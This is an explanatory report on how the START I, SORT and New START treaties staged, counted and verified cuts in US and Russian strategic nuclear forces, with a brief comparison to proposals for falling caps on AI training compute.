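# Stepwise cuts in strategic nuclear arms from START I to New START, and what they suggest for falling caps on AI compute

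## What did START I, SORT and New START limit?

START I, SORT and New START are treaties that lowered the ceilings on the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. The two governments signed START I (the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) in 1991, SORT (the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or Moscow Treaty) in 2002 and New START in 2010. They also signed START II in 1993, but it never took effect. New START expired on 5 February 2026 and nothing replaced it. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen that November and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their joint statement included no steps toward new limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

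### The weapons

All of these treaties deal with strategic weapons, which are nuclear weapons with intercontinental reach. There are three kinds. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is fired from an underground silo, a truck or a train. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in a submarine's hull. A heavy bomber is a long-range aircraft that carries nuclear bombs or cruise missiles. The missile or bomber that carries a warhead to its target is called the delivery vehicle, and the silo, truck or tube that fires a missile is its launcher. Each warhead on a missile travels inside its own reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere, so inspectors can count the warheads by counting the shells.

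The number of warheads per vehicle varies widely. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the American force when New START expired. The 400 deployed ICBMs carried one warhead each, though about half of them could have carried three. The submarine missiles carried four or five on average and could have carried eight. The bombers carried no weapons from day to day, since the Air Force had put them into storage in 1992, but crews could have loaded hundreds of them within days or weeks. The number of strategic weapons a country has therefore depends on whether one counts vehicles, the warheads now on them, or the warheads they could carry.

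### Why the treaties count missiles and launchers as well as warheads

The first agreements, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) of the 1970s, mainly counted launchers, and they capped forces without cutting them much. The 1972 Interim Agreement froze ICBM silos at the numbers each side already had, 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The United States could still go from 656 submarine tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950, if it scrapped an equal number of older launchers. The two leaders signed SALT II in 1979, but it never entered into force. It would have lowered a ceiling of 2,400 delivery vehicles to 2,250. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* puts the resulting Soviet cut at roughly 270 vehicles and notes that the United States, already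 under the limit, could have built more.

A freeze on launchers does not cap warheads, because one missile can carry several separately aimed warheads (known as MIRVs, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles). *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, reports that the new Minuteman III missile would take the Minuteman force from about 1,100 reentry vehicles to about 2,100, and that the United States had no plans for more land-based launchers. The United States could therefore nearly double the number of warheads on that force and stay within the agreement.

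Counting only warheads also fails, because warheads are small enough to hide from satellites under a nose cone or in a bunker, and a missile cut from three warheads to one can be loaded with three again. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control* reports that Russian negotiators raised the reloading problem in 2002, when the United States proposed to limit deployed warheads but keep the surplus warheads and the missiles that had carried them. They argued that the United States could put the stored warheads back and exceed the limit fairly quickly. Despite this objection, SORT set no limit on delivery vehicles.

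Silos, submarines and bombers are much better to count because they are big, expensive and slow to build, and START I relied heavily on counting them. The U.S. Department of State's text of the treaty, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, treats a deployed missile and its launcher as one unit. It presumes that every deployed launcher contains a missile, so neither side could lower its total by removing missiles from their silos. New weapons begin to count at points that an outsider has some chance of noticing. A submarine's tubes count once the shipyard launches the submarine, and a bomber counts once its airframe first leaves the assembly building. A silo counts once the digging and concrete work are finished, or twelve months after digging began, whichever comes first.

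New START added a ceiling on launchers and bombers, whether or not they were in service. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains this as a guard against "break out", a rapid expansion by a side that has kept a large stock of empty launchers in reserve. The treaty monitored spare missiles but did not limit their number, which makes sense once launchers are capped, because a spare missile adds little without a spare launcher to fire it.

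### From signature to entry into force

Signing a treaty settles its text but does not yet oblige either government to cut anything. Each government must first ratify the treaty by completing the approval process its own constitution requires. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent, so 34 senators can block a treaty in a full Senate, which gives them bargaining power. (A president can instead conclude an executive agreement and submit it to a simple majority in both houses of Congress, as the Bush administration considered doing for SORT.) In Russia, both chambers of parliament vote. The treaty enters into force and becomes binding when the two governments exchange instruments of ratification, the formal documents that record their consent.

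New START took ten months to go from signature to entry into force. Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed it in Prague on 8 April 2010. The Senate approved it by 71 votes to 26 on 22 December, and both chambers of Russia's parliament followed in late January 2011. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov exchanged the instruments of ratification on 5 February, bringing the treaty into force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). SORT took about a year. START I took three years and four months, because the Soviet Union dissolved after the signing and left four states with strategic weapons on their soil.

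START II never entered into force. The United States ratified the original treaty in 1996 and Russia completed its approval in 2000, but Russia had attached conditions that Congress never met, and the two countries never exchanged the instruments of ratification. The Arms Control Association's *START II and Its Extension Protocol at a Glance* has the chronology.

START I and New START each gave the parties seven years from entry into force to make their cuts. Slow ratification therefore pushed the deadline back, and the last START I reductions fell due more than ten years after the treaty was signed. SORT's deadline was a fixed calendar date.

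### The four treaties side by side

| | START I | START II | SORT | New START |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 31 July 1991 | 3 January 1993 | 24 May 2002 | 8 April 2010 |
| Entered into force | 5 December 1994 | Never | 1 June 2003 | 5 February 2011 |
| Warhead ceiling, each side | 6,000 (attributed) | 3,000 to 3,500 (attributed) | 1,700 to 2,200 | 1,550 |
| Delivery-vehicle ceiling, each side | 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers | None of its own; START I's limit continued | None | 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not |
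| Deadline for the cuts | 5 December 2001 | 1 January 2003; a 1997 protocol, also never in force, would have moved it to 31 December 2007 | 31 December 2012 | 5 February 2018 |
| Fate | Both sides met the deadline; expired 5 December 2009 | Russia renounced it on 14 June 2002 | New START replaced it on 5 February 2011 | Both sides met the deadline; extended in 2021; expired 5 February 2026 |

The Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance* calls START I the first treaty to require reductions in American and Soviet strategic weapons, which separates it from SALT. It was by far the most detailed of the three treaties that took effect. Its articles run to 36 pages in the State Department's edition, not counting the annexes and protocols. Besides the two main ceilings, it capped the total throw-weight of each side's missiles, roughly their lifting power, at 3,600 metric tons. It also set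 sublimits, lower ceilings on one class of weapon within the overall total. One allowed no more than 154 deployed heavy ICBMs, which only the Soviet Union had.

SORT, by contrast, takes up less than three pages in the Public Papers of the Presidents' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2002). It sets one numerical limit, expressed as a range, and lets each side decide the make-up of its own force. Each side had to meet the limit by 31 December 2012, the day the treaty itself would expire, but New START replaced SORT almost two years earlier. The limit therefore never legally bound either side, although both were reducing toward it.

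The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2010), the text of New START, lets each party divide the overall ceilings among its types of weapon as it likes, as SORT did. It also brings back inspections and limits on delivery vehicles, which START I had and SORT lacked.

### Why the warhead ceilings do not subtract

The three figures in the warhead row, 6,000, 2,200 and 1,550, are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. The Arms Control Association's New START fact sheet puts the New START limit 74 percent below START I's ceiling. The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't account for the difference in units.

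START I attributed a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile or bomber, regardless of how many it really carried. SORT had no counting rules, and the United States applied its own. New START counted the actual reentry vehicles on each deployed missile but counted every bomber as one warhead, regardless of how many weapons it carried. An American bomber equipped with 20 nuclear cruise missiles normally counted as 10 warheads under START I, would have counted as 20 under START II, and counted as one under New START.

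The Congressional Research Service calculated how much the counting rule affected the American warhead total under SORT. The official count left out submarines in overhaul, bombers assigned to conventional units, and four Trident submarines that the Navy had converted to carry conventional weapons but that could have carried nearly 800 strategic warheads. Counting all the warheads these systems could carry would have put the total at nearly 4,000, compared with the official 1,700 to 2,200. That is a cut of about a third from START I's 6,000, while the official figures suggest a cut of nearly two-thirds.

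New START's figure has a similar bias. Its rules gave a lower total than START I's would have for much the same force, both because of how they counted bombers and because a missile carrying half the warheads it could hold was counted as carrying only that half. The real reduction was large, but smaller than 74 percent. Delivery vehicles are a safer comparison because START I and New START both counted each deployed missile and each deployed heavy bomber as one. That ceiling fell from 1,600 to 700, or by a little over half.

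### A ratchet, and two questions

Applied to limits, a ratchet is a series in which each step is lower than the last and hard to reverse. The preamble to New START describes something similar, a "step-by-step process of reducing and limiting nuclear arms" that the parties hoped to extend to other countries.

It is less clear whether the START series was a ratchet. The ceilings did come down, allowing for changes in counting, but the treaties did less to stop arsenals from growing again. A country that has blown up a silo or cut up a submarine needs years to replace it, so the cuts in launchers were fairly durable. The warhead cuts were easier to reverse, because none of these treaties required a country to destroy the warheads it took off its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that both arsenals could nearly double if each side loaded its existing missiles and bombers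 to the maximum, though it thinks a full reloading highly unlikely. The parties could also legally withdraw at short notice, six months for START I and three for SORT or New START.

This history now interests some people outside arms control who want falling limits on artificial intelligence. They usually propose limiting training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train an AI model. A compute cap would be a legal ceiling on the training compute of any single model. Compute, like a missile silo, is a proxy for what people worry about, and capping it has the same weakness as the 1972 freeze. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a training method yields for each unit of compute, can rise while the cap stays fixed, much as the Minuteman force gained warheads without gaining silos. A fixed cap would then permit increasingly capable models, so governments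 that wanted to hold capability down would have to keep lowering the cap.

The remaining questions are what made each reduction negotiable between governments that distrusted each other for most of the period, and whether governments could lower a cap on AI training compute in the same way.

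## How were the reductions spread over time?

START I divided its seven-year reduction period into three steps, each with its own ceilings. New START set only a final deadline.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev agreed on the three steps at their Washington summit in June 1990, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology*. The United States had proposed phases as early as 1982, but that plan covered missiles in the first phase and bombers in the second. Nearly all Soviet forces would have been subject to the first phase, because even in 1990 bombers made up only 6 percent of Soviet delivery vehicles, compared with 26 percent of American ones. START I instead lowered the overall totals, which left each side mostly free to choose which weapons to cut first.

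### START I's ceilings

Article II of the State Department's *START Treaty* text sets ceilings to be met 36, 60 and 84 months after entry into force. The deadlines were therefore 5 December of 1997, 1999 and 2001. The starting totals below are those the two governments declared for 1 September 1990.

| | United States, 1990 | Soviet Union, 1990 | Ceiling, Dec 1997 | Ceiling, Dec 1999 | Ceiling, Dec 2001 |
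|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 2,246 | 2,500 | 2,100 | 1,900 | 1,600 |
| Attributed warheads | 10,563 | 10,271 | 9,150 | 7,950 | 6,000 |
| Of these, on ballistic missiles | 8,210 | 9,416 | 8,050 | 6,750 | 4,900 |

Each interim ceiling applied from its deadline "and thereafter", so a party could not meet it for one count and then build back above it.

Both sides had the same ceilings but different starting points, and meeting the 1997 ceilings removed most of the difference. To reach them from its 1990 totals, the Soviet Union had to remove 400 delivery vehicles and 1,366 missile warheads, while the United States had to remove 146 and 160. Two countries exactly at the 1997 ceilings would then have had to make identical cuts, and the required pace rose from 600 attributed warheads a year up to 1999 to 975 a year up to 2001.

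Some limits had no interim steps. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a copy of the official American commentary, explains that warheads on mobile missiles needed none because both sides were already under the final limit of 1,100. The only limit on throw-weight was 3,600 metric tons, to be met by 2001. The Soviet Union started at 6,626 tons and had to cut almost half, while the United States, at 2,361 tons, was already under the limit.

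### What the interim ceilings were for

A government that cuts its forces first risks that the other side won't follow. If START I had set only the 2001 ceiling, one side could have cut straight to 6,000 attributed warheads and then faced more than 10,000 on the other side for years, without either side breaking the treaty. The interim ceilings limited that gap. After December 1997, a side already at 6,000 could lawfully face at most 3,150 more warheads than it had, and after December 1999, at most 1,950 more.

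The interim limits also meant that a government that couldn't or wouldn't make its cuts would be in breach after three years, when the other side might still have as many as 9,150 attributed warheads and could stop cutting. With a single deadline, a government that falls behind isn't in breach until the deadline passes, even if the data make its slow progress obvious.

The protection was incomplete, because the steepest cut came after the last interim date. A party could comply fully through 1999 and still have to remove a quarter of its remaining warheads.

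### The yearly quota for heavy missiles

The overall ceilings also allowed a country to scrap its oldest weapons first and delay cutting the ones its rival most wanted gone. In 1990 the Soviet Union had 413 missiles of three old types, the SS-11, SS-13 and SS-17. By retiring only those, it could have met the 1997 ceiling on delivery vehicles while keeping every SS-18, the heavy ICBM that counted as ten warheads.

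The U.S. and Soviet delegations exchanged letters on 30 July 1991, the day before START I was signed. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Letters Signed by U.S. and Soviet Representatives* (1991), the Soviet Union undertakes to reduce its deployed heavy missiles and their launchers "evenly during all phases", by at least 22 a year. Seven years at 22 a year comes to 154, half of the 308 it had. The remaining 154 missiles, at ten warheads each, give the treaty's sublimit of 1,540 heavy-missile warheads.

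According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of Letters Exchanged by the Heads of Delegation*, an official American commentary, the quota started afresh each year, so if the Soviet Union destroyed 30 launchers in one year, it still had to destroy 22 the next. It had to destroy the silos rather than convert them, because a converted silo could later have held an SS-18 again. The commentary adds that the negotiators put the schedule in a letter outside the treaty to accommodate Soviet domestic politics. The Soviet foreign minister, Alexander Bessmertnykh, separately confirmed that it was legally binding.

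Reductions ran well ahead of schedule at first and then nearly stopped. Removing 22 missiles a year from entry into force would have left 242 in December 1997. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Forces* lists 186 in July 1997. Part of the early drop came in Kazakhstan, where, according to a Defense Threat Reduction Agency report, the Russian military blew up the SS-18 silos as it abandoned the bases. Over the next two and a half years the count fell by only six, to 180, and by July 2001 it was 166. Russia stayed ahead of the cumulative schedule throughout, but the later numbers are hard to reconcile with an annual quota that gave no credit for earlier removals.

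### How fast the two sides cut under START I

When START I took effect on 5 December 1994, both sides had already made much of the reduction that the 1997 ceilings required. The State Department's *START Treaty Final Reductions* (2001) gives their totals for that day. The United States was under all three ceilings, while the former Soviet states were under the ceiling for delivery vehicles but 418 over the one for attributed warheads. The negotiators had designed the steps around the forces of 1990, more than four years earlier.

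Delivery vehicles were cut fastest. By late 1996, five years before the final deadline, the United States had made 99 percent of its required cut in these vehicles and the former Soviet states 82 percent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Arms Reductions Roll On*.

Warhead reductions took longer. In the table below, the 1997 figures come from the Federation of American Scientists' fact sheet *START Treaty* (1997). Those for 2000 and July 2001 come from two Arms Control Association tables, *U.S. and Soviet/Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces* and *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*.

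| Attributed warheads | Ceiling in force | United States | Former Soviet states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1994 | None yet | 8,824 | 9,568 |
| July 1997 | None yet | 7,957 | 7,946 |
| January 2000 | 7,950 | 7,763 | 6,998 |
| July 2001 | 7,950 | 7,013 | 5,988 |
| 5 December 2001 | 6,000 | 5,949 | 5,520 (projected) |

In July 1997 the United States was seven warheads above an interim ceiling that would not take effect for another two and a half years. It removed 194 warheads in that time, then more than 1,800 in the two years before the final deadline. The former Soviet states kept cutting throughout and got below 6,000 warheads months before the deadline.

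The order in which the United States removed weapons explains the American pattern. Between 1990 and 2000 it removed 449 Minuteman II missiles and 243 older B-52 bombers from the count. That was more than its required cut in delivery vehicles, but each missile or bomber counted as only one warhead. The United States therefore still had most of its warhead cuts to make after it had met the vehicle ceiling.

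Much of the last-minute reduction came from weapons that stayed in service. Between July and December 2001, the American total fell by 1,064 warheads but only 61 delivery vehicles. No vehicle then counted as more than ten warheads, so retiring those 61 removed at most 610 warheads from the total. The rest must have come from lowering the number of warheads attributed to the remaining weapons, which START I allowed within limits. Doing so is much quicker than demolishing silos. The Air Force took from December 1993 to December 1997 to destroy the 150 Minuteman II silos around Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri.

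The late finish caused slight awkwardness. In a statement quoted by the Acronym Institute, the Russian Foreign Ministry said that Russia had come down to 1,136 delivery vehicles and 5,518 warheads by the deadline, and that it expected the United States to reach the required levels too.

### One deadline in New START

New START did not require either side to be at any particular level until 5 February 2018, but the two governments exchanged data every six months, so the reductions are easy to trace.

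The 2011 figures below are from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Some New START data released* (2011). Those for 2012 to 2014 are from the State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2012) and its 2013, 2014 and 2015 editions. The last two counts are from articles by Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists, *New START Data* (2017) and *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* (2018).

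| | US deployed vehicles | US warheads | Russian deployed vehicles | Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 882 | 1,800 | 521 | 1,537 |
| March 2012 | 812 | 1,737 | 494 | 1,492 |
| March 2013 | 792 | 1,654 | 492 | 1,480 |
| March 2014 | 778 | 1,585 | 498 | 1,512 |
| September 2014 | 794 | 1,642 | 528 | 1,643 |
| September 2017 | 660 | 1,393 | 505 | 1,561 |
| February 2018 | 652 | 1,350 | 527 | 1,444 |
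| Limit from 5 February 2018 | 700 | 1,550 | 700 | 1,550 |

The United States had the most to cut, particularly under the limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. It started at 1,124 and fell to 952 by March 2014 and 820 by early 2017. Most of what it scrapped in those years was already out of use. The Federation of American Scientists' *New START 2017* (2017) calls these "phantom" launchers, retired ones that still counted toward the limit because they contained certain equipment. In the final cuts, which affected the working force, the Air Force removed the nuclear capability of some bombers and the Navy reduced the launch tubes on its Ohio-class submarines. The United States met all three limits in August 2017, about six months early, according to the Arms Control Association (2018).

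Russia was already under both limits on deployed arms when New START took effect. It exceeded only the limit on total launchers and bombers, deployed or not, and cut these from 865 to 779 by the deadline. Its deployed warheads rose to 1,796 in September 2016, 246 above the coming limit, then fell by 352 over the next seventeen months, partly because Russia removed warheads from some of its missiles.

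Over the whole seven years the United States cut its deployed warheads by 25 percent and Russia by 6 percent.

### Why one deadline was enough in 2010

The most likely reason is that so little was left to cut. START I had required each side to remove more than 4,000 attributed warheads. When New START took effect, the United States was 250 warheads over the limit and Russia was under it. If the United States had put off every cut until the last day, Russia would have faced 1,800 American warheads with about 1,540 of its own, a much smaller gap than those START I's interim ceilings guarded against.

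The negotiators knew those totals only roughly. A START I data sheet, *START Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms*, records 1,198 American and 814 Russian delivery vehicles on 1 January 2009, both far below the old ceiling of 1,600. The Russian figure overstated how much Russia still had to cut, because START I counted every deployed launcher as loaded. By then each government had watched the other meet three START I deadlines, and SORT had already set just a single deadline.

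The lack of interim ceilings became a problem in 2016, when the Russian total reached 1,796 warheads. Mac Thornberry, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the rise proved the treaty a "mistake and a failure", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Numbers Games* reported. Kristensen regarded the rise as a temporary effect of Russia's modernization program, and the figures for the next seventeen months confirmed this. But the treaty had no interim ceiling that could have settled the argument at the time. If the negotiators had set one at 1,675 warheads, halfway between the American starting total and the final limit, Russia would have been in clear violation. Russia would also have known this in advance and could have retired older missiles sooner or brought in new ones more slowly.

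## When did a missile, silo, submarine or bomber count as removed?

Under START I, a weapon usually stopped counting toward the ceilings only after its owner had destroyed it in a prescribed way. New START accepted cheaper and less destructive methods, which led to a long argument over whether the United States had really disabled 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers.

### Demolition under START I

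START I's rules are in a separate protocol on "conversion or elimination", the procedures by which a country alters or destroys a weapon so that it no longer counts. The State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination* (1996) is very specific, setting the depth of each hole in metres and the length of truck chassis that a crew had to cut off.

To eliminate a silo, the crew first moved the missile and all support equipment at least a kilometre away. Elimination officially began when the silo door was opened. The crew then had to destroy the silo and the structure at its mouth, either by digging down at least eight metres or by blasting to a depth of at least six. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency reported that the explosions in Kazakhstan left craters up to 25 metres across. The hole then had to stay open for 90 days so that the other side's satellites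 could photograph it before the owner could fill it with earth. American contractors blew up the last of 450 silos in North Dakota on 24 August 2001, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *August 24, 2001*.

START I presumed that every deployed launcher held a missile, so even an empty silo counted as one deployed missile until the crew destroying it reached the required depth. Article III of the State Department's treaty text treated a missile that had left its silo but stayed at the same base as still inside, so that it did not count twice, as both deployed and spare.

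Once a silo was gone, its owner could scrap the missile or keep it as a spare, according to *START I*, an official American legal analysis. The treaty had no set procedure for destroying missiles from silos or submarines.

Missiles carried on trucks or trains had to be destroyed while inspectors watched, presumably because these missiles don't depend on a silo. The inspectors first confirmed each missile's type on site and read its identifying number. The crew burned or blew up any solid fuel left in the stages. They then crushed, flattened, blew up or cut in two the motor cases and the front section that held the reentry vehicles. They also had to crush, blow up or cut apart the canister in which the missile travelled.

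To remove a launcher truck, the crew took off the mechanism that raises the missile upright and cut the mechanism's frame in two. They cut its mountings off the truck, then took at least 78 centimetres off the chassis behind the rear axle. The owner could use the shortened truck for other work but could not weld anything on to lengthen it again.

A submarine went to a declared shipyard with its missile tubes empty and their hatches open. The yard could remove the whole missile section of the hull, or it could cut out the tubes and the surrounding hull, saw each tube in two and leave the pieces in the open beside the boat. The submarine could return to sea with a plain section in place of what was removed, as long as satellites could distinguish it from a missile submarine.

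To eliminate a heavy bomber, workers cut off its tail, then its wings, and then cut the fuselage in two. They had to cut the fuselage well away from the joints where the factory had assembled the aircraft, which made it much harder to put back together.

| START I | When it left the count | Time allowed for the work | Time on view to satellites | On-site inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silo | When the crew had destroyed it to the required depth | 180 days | Throughout, then 90 days | None |
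| Mobile missile | When the crew had finished every step | No limit | None required | Inspectors watched the work |
| Mobile launcher | When the crew had finished every step | No limit | None required | Inspectors watched the work |
| Submarine tubes | When the yard had removed all the hatches and the fairings around them | 270 days to remove the missile section, 180 to cut out the tubes | Throughout, plus at least 10 days if the yard cut out the tubes | None |
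| Heavy bomber | When the crew had cut off the tail | 60 days | Throughout, then 90 days or until an inspection | Allowed at the end, or at the start for bombers equipped with nuclear cruise missiles |

A submarine or bomber stopped counting well before it was fully dismantled. A shipyard could remove a submarine's missile hatches in time for a treaty deadline and spend months afterwards cutting up the hull. The early steps were still good evidence, because satellites could see them and a submarine without hatches or a bomber without a tail was unusable.

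START I also let a country keep a bomber by converting it to carry only conventional weapons. The country had to alter the weapons bays and the attachment points under the wings so they could no longer hold nuclear weapons. The aircraft then stood at a viewing site for up to 20 days in case the other side wanted to inspect it. Conversion is much easier to undo than cutting off the tail. New START also allowed countries to convert submarine launch tubes.

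### Cheaper methods under New START

In July 2009 the American and Russian presidents told their negotiators to make verification simpler and less costly. The Congressional Research Service calls the resulting New START rules for removing weapons "far less demanding" than START I's. The American government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explained the rules to the Senate. To eliminate a weapon, the owner had to make it inoperable. To convert a launcher or bomber, the owner had to make it incapable of using the missiles or nuclear weapons that had made it count, in a way the other side could confirm.

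Under New START, one cut through a wing, the tail or the fuselage was enough to remove a bomber from the count. For a solid-fuel missile, the crew had to destroy only the first stage. Launching the missile or burning its first stage on a test stand also removed it from the count. In 2024, nine of the 14 American missiles that left the count did so in one of those two ways, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025).

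Silos also became cheaper to remove. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, contractors buried each 110-ton door and filled the shaft with earth and gravel. *Last of deactivated Malmstrom missile silos eliminated* (Air Force Times, 2014) reports that the base considered this faster and cheaper than the START I methods. Bradley (2014), in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 32*, put the cost at $6 million for 50 silos, or $120,000 each.

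New START also shortened the time the remains had to stay on display, usually from 90 days to 60. It gave inspectors 30 days to visit a demolished silo, whereas START I had relied on satellites alone to check silos. But it reduced checking for mobile missiles and launchers, because inspectors now examined the pieces afterwards instead of watching the crew at work.

New START also allowed a party to devise its own method for eliminating silos and for converting submarine tubes or bombers. The party had to describe the new method to the other side but did not have to wait for approval before using it. If the other side had questions, the two governments took them to the Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC), which handled questions about carrying out the treaty, and the party had to demonstrate the method there or on site. The treaty did not specify what would happen if the demonstration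 failed to convince the other side. Whether the party used a listed method or a new one, it also had to exhibit the first converted item of each type.

### The dispute over Trident tubes and B-52H bombers

The United States used conversion heavily. The Navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines, which removed 56 tubes from the count and left 280. The Air Force converted 41 B-52H bombers to carry only conventional weapons.

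Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, looked into the conversion methods in *New START controversies* (2018). As he understood it, the Navy removed each tube's gas generator, which ejects the missile, and bolted the tube's cover shut. He had no details of the bomber conversion but believed the main issue was a socket connecting the aircraft's equipment to a nuclear weapon's arming mechanism.

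On 27 February 2018, the month of New START's deadline, Russia's Foreign Ministry publicly objected that the United States had reached the limits partly by excluding these tubes and bombers (TASS, *Russia urges US to ensure that contested points on New START Treaty*). The ministry said Russia could not confirm that the tubes could no longer launch missiles or that the bombers could no longer carry nuclear weapons. By October, it was saying of the American claim to have met the limits, "We cannot verify that" (TASS, 2018).

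The Arms Control Association reported that the United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, the most that New START allowed. Adding back the 56 tubes and 41 bombers would have brought the total to 897. The United States would still have met the limits on deployed forces, because an empty tube did not count as a deployed launcher. Even if all 41 bombers had counted as deployed, the number of deployed missiles and bombers would have risen only from 652 to 693, below the limit of 700.

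Russia objected mainly that the Navy could reverse the changes by putting the gas generators back and unbolting the covers. According to Podvig, the United States did not deny this. It replied that New START did not explicitly require a conversion to be irreversible, and that while the treaty was in force, Russian inspectors could check that the tubes were still disabled.

Podvig at first thought Russia probably had the better case. The treaty gave Russia the right to confirm the result, and a tube that could be made to work again looked to him more like an empty launcher, which should count. He suggested pouring concrete into the tubes. He then added a correction after a reader pointed him to the Protocol's list of conversion procedures. A party could use any procedure on the list, which included removing the gas generators. He concluded that Russia's argument was weaker than he had thought,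 though not baseless.

The American position seems stronger on the treaty's text. "Incapable" does not have to mean permanently incapable, and the Navy used a type of method the negotiators had accepted. Russia may also have helped create the problem. Podvig understood that the treaty lacked more specific procedures partly because Russia had complained about the cost of conversion and elimination under START I.

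A smaller complaint concerned four silos at American missile bases. START I had counted them as training launchers, but the United States now called them "training silos" and left them out of its count. It argued that they did not meet New START's definition of a training launcher because they were replicas that could not launch a missile. Podvig largely agreed, but thought the United States should show the Russians why it had changed the classification.

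In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement setting out their disagreement but never issued one. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2023) was still demanding a settlement five years after the deadline.

American plans have since supported Russia's point that the conversions could be reversed, at least for the bombers. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress authorised but did not require the Air Force to make the converted B-52Hs nuclear-capable again once New START expired, according to The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. In Senate testimony, Billingslea (2025), a former American arms control envoy, urged the government to prepare to "re-convert" the submarine tubes as well. It is unclear how much work the tubes would need. The American reply to Russia had relied on inspections under the treaty, so it offered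 Russia no protection once the treaty ended.

Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said the United States could put up to 2,000 warheads on the converted weapons, according to Interfax. That looks too high, because at eight warheads per missile and 20 cruise missiles per bomber, the 56 tubes and 41 bombers could carry about 1,270. Adding that many would still have nearly doubled the 1,350 deployed warheads the United States declared in February 2018. The United States had enough spare missiles to fill the tubes, since State Department data list 239 Trident missiles outside their launch tubes.

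### Why the warheads remained

In both treaties, a "warhead" was a unit for counting rather than a particular object. The official American commentary on START I (Federation of American Scientists' copy) calls it "a unit of account", and the analysis of New START uses the same phrase. A country lowered its total by removing delivery vehicles or by putting, or agreeing to put, fewer warheads on the ones it kept. It could then store or dismantle the surplus warheads.

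Verifying that a country had destroyed its warheads would have been much harder than verifying that it had destroyed a silo. Inspectors would have needed access to some of the most secret plants in either country, and a way to tell a real warhead from a dummy without learning how the real one was built. The US position in the 2002 talks showed that it also wanted to keep warheads in reserve. In 2010 the US government told the Senate that it wanted later negotiations with Russia to cover stored warheads.

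Each country therefore dismantles warheads on its own schedule. The Pantex Plant in Texas, which does this work for the United States, took about 15 years to dismantle the stockpile of 400 W84 warheads, according to *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* (2026).

START I made uploading (putting warheads back on missiles) somewhat harder. Each side could reduce the number of warheads attributed to its existing missile types by no more than 1,250 in total. If the United States lowered the number on its Minuteman III missiles, it had to destroy the platform that held each missile's reentry vehicles and fit a new one. Other missile types needed a new platform only if the number was lowered by more than two per missile, so a missile that had lost one or two warheads could keep its old platform, with the empty places still on it.

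New START counted actual reentry vehicles, which made it simpler to take warheads off missiles, and the Air Force finished reducing its Minuteman III missiles to one warhead each in 2014. The remaining obstacles to putting warheads back were the warhead limit, which lapsed with the treaty, and the time needed to take them out of storage and load them. In February 2026, just after New START expired, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said in Geneva that the United States retained "non-deployed nuclear capacity" that it could use if the president directed. The Cipher Brief's *After New START, America Weighs a New Nuclear Strategy* puts this reserve at about 1,900 stored warheads and bombs.

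## Why did the limits become simpler from START I to New START?

START I set separate limits on particular kinds of weapon, mostly because American negotiators feared certain kinds of Soviet missile. By 2010 those fears had faded and both governments wanted to decide the mix of their own forces, so New START had only three numerical limits. It also counted warheads differently, which lowered both countries' totals before either had removed a weapon.

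### What each START I sublimit was for

START I allowed each side 6,000 attributed warheads, of which no more than 4,900 could be on ballistic missiles, 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ICBMs. It also limited throw-weight, the payload that each side's missiles could lift.

Heavy ICBMs worried the United States most. A Soviet SS-18 carried ten warheads, enough to attack five silos with two warheads each. Five Minuteman III silos held up to fifteen warheads, so a country that fired such missiles first could destroy more warheads than it used. Destroying one SS-18 in its silo would also eliminate ten warheads, so both sides had a reason to shoot early in a crisis. Edward Rowny, an American arms negotiator, recalled that the original aim of the START talks was to halve the SS-18 force. The treaty did so and also banned new types of heavy missile. According to *START* (1991), an American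 fact sheet, the Soviet Union could not put heavy missiles on mobile launchers or download them, which means removing warheads to lower their warhead count.

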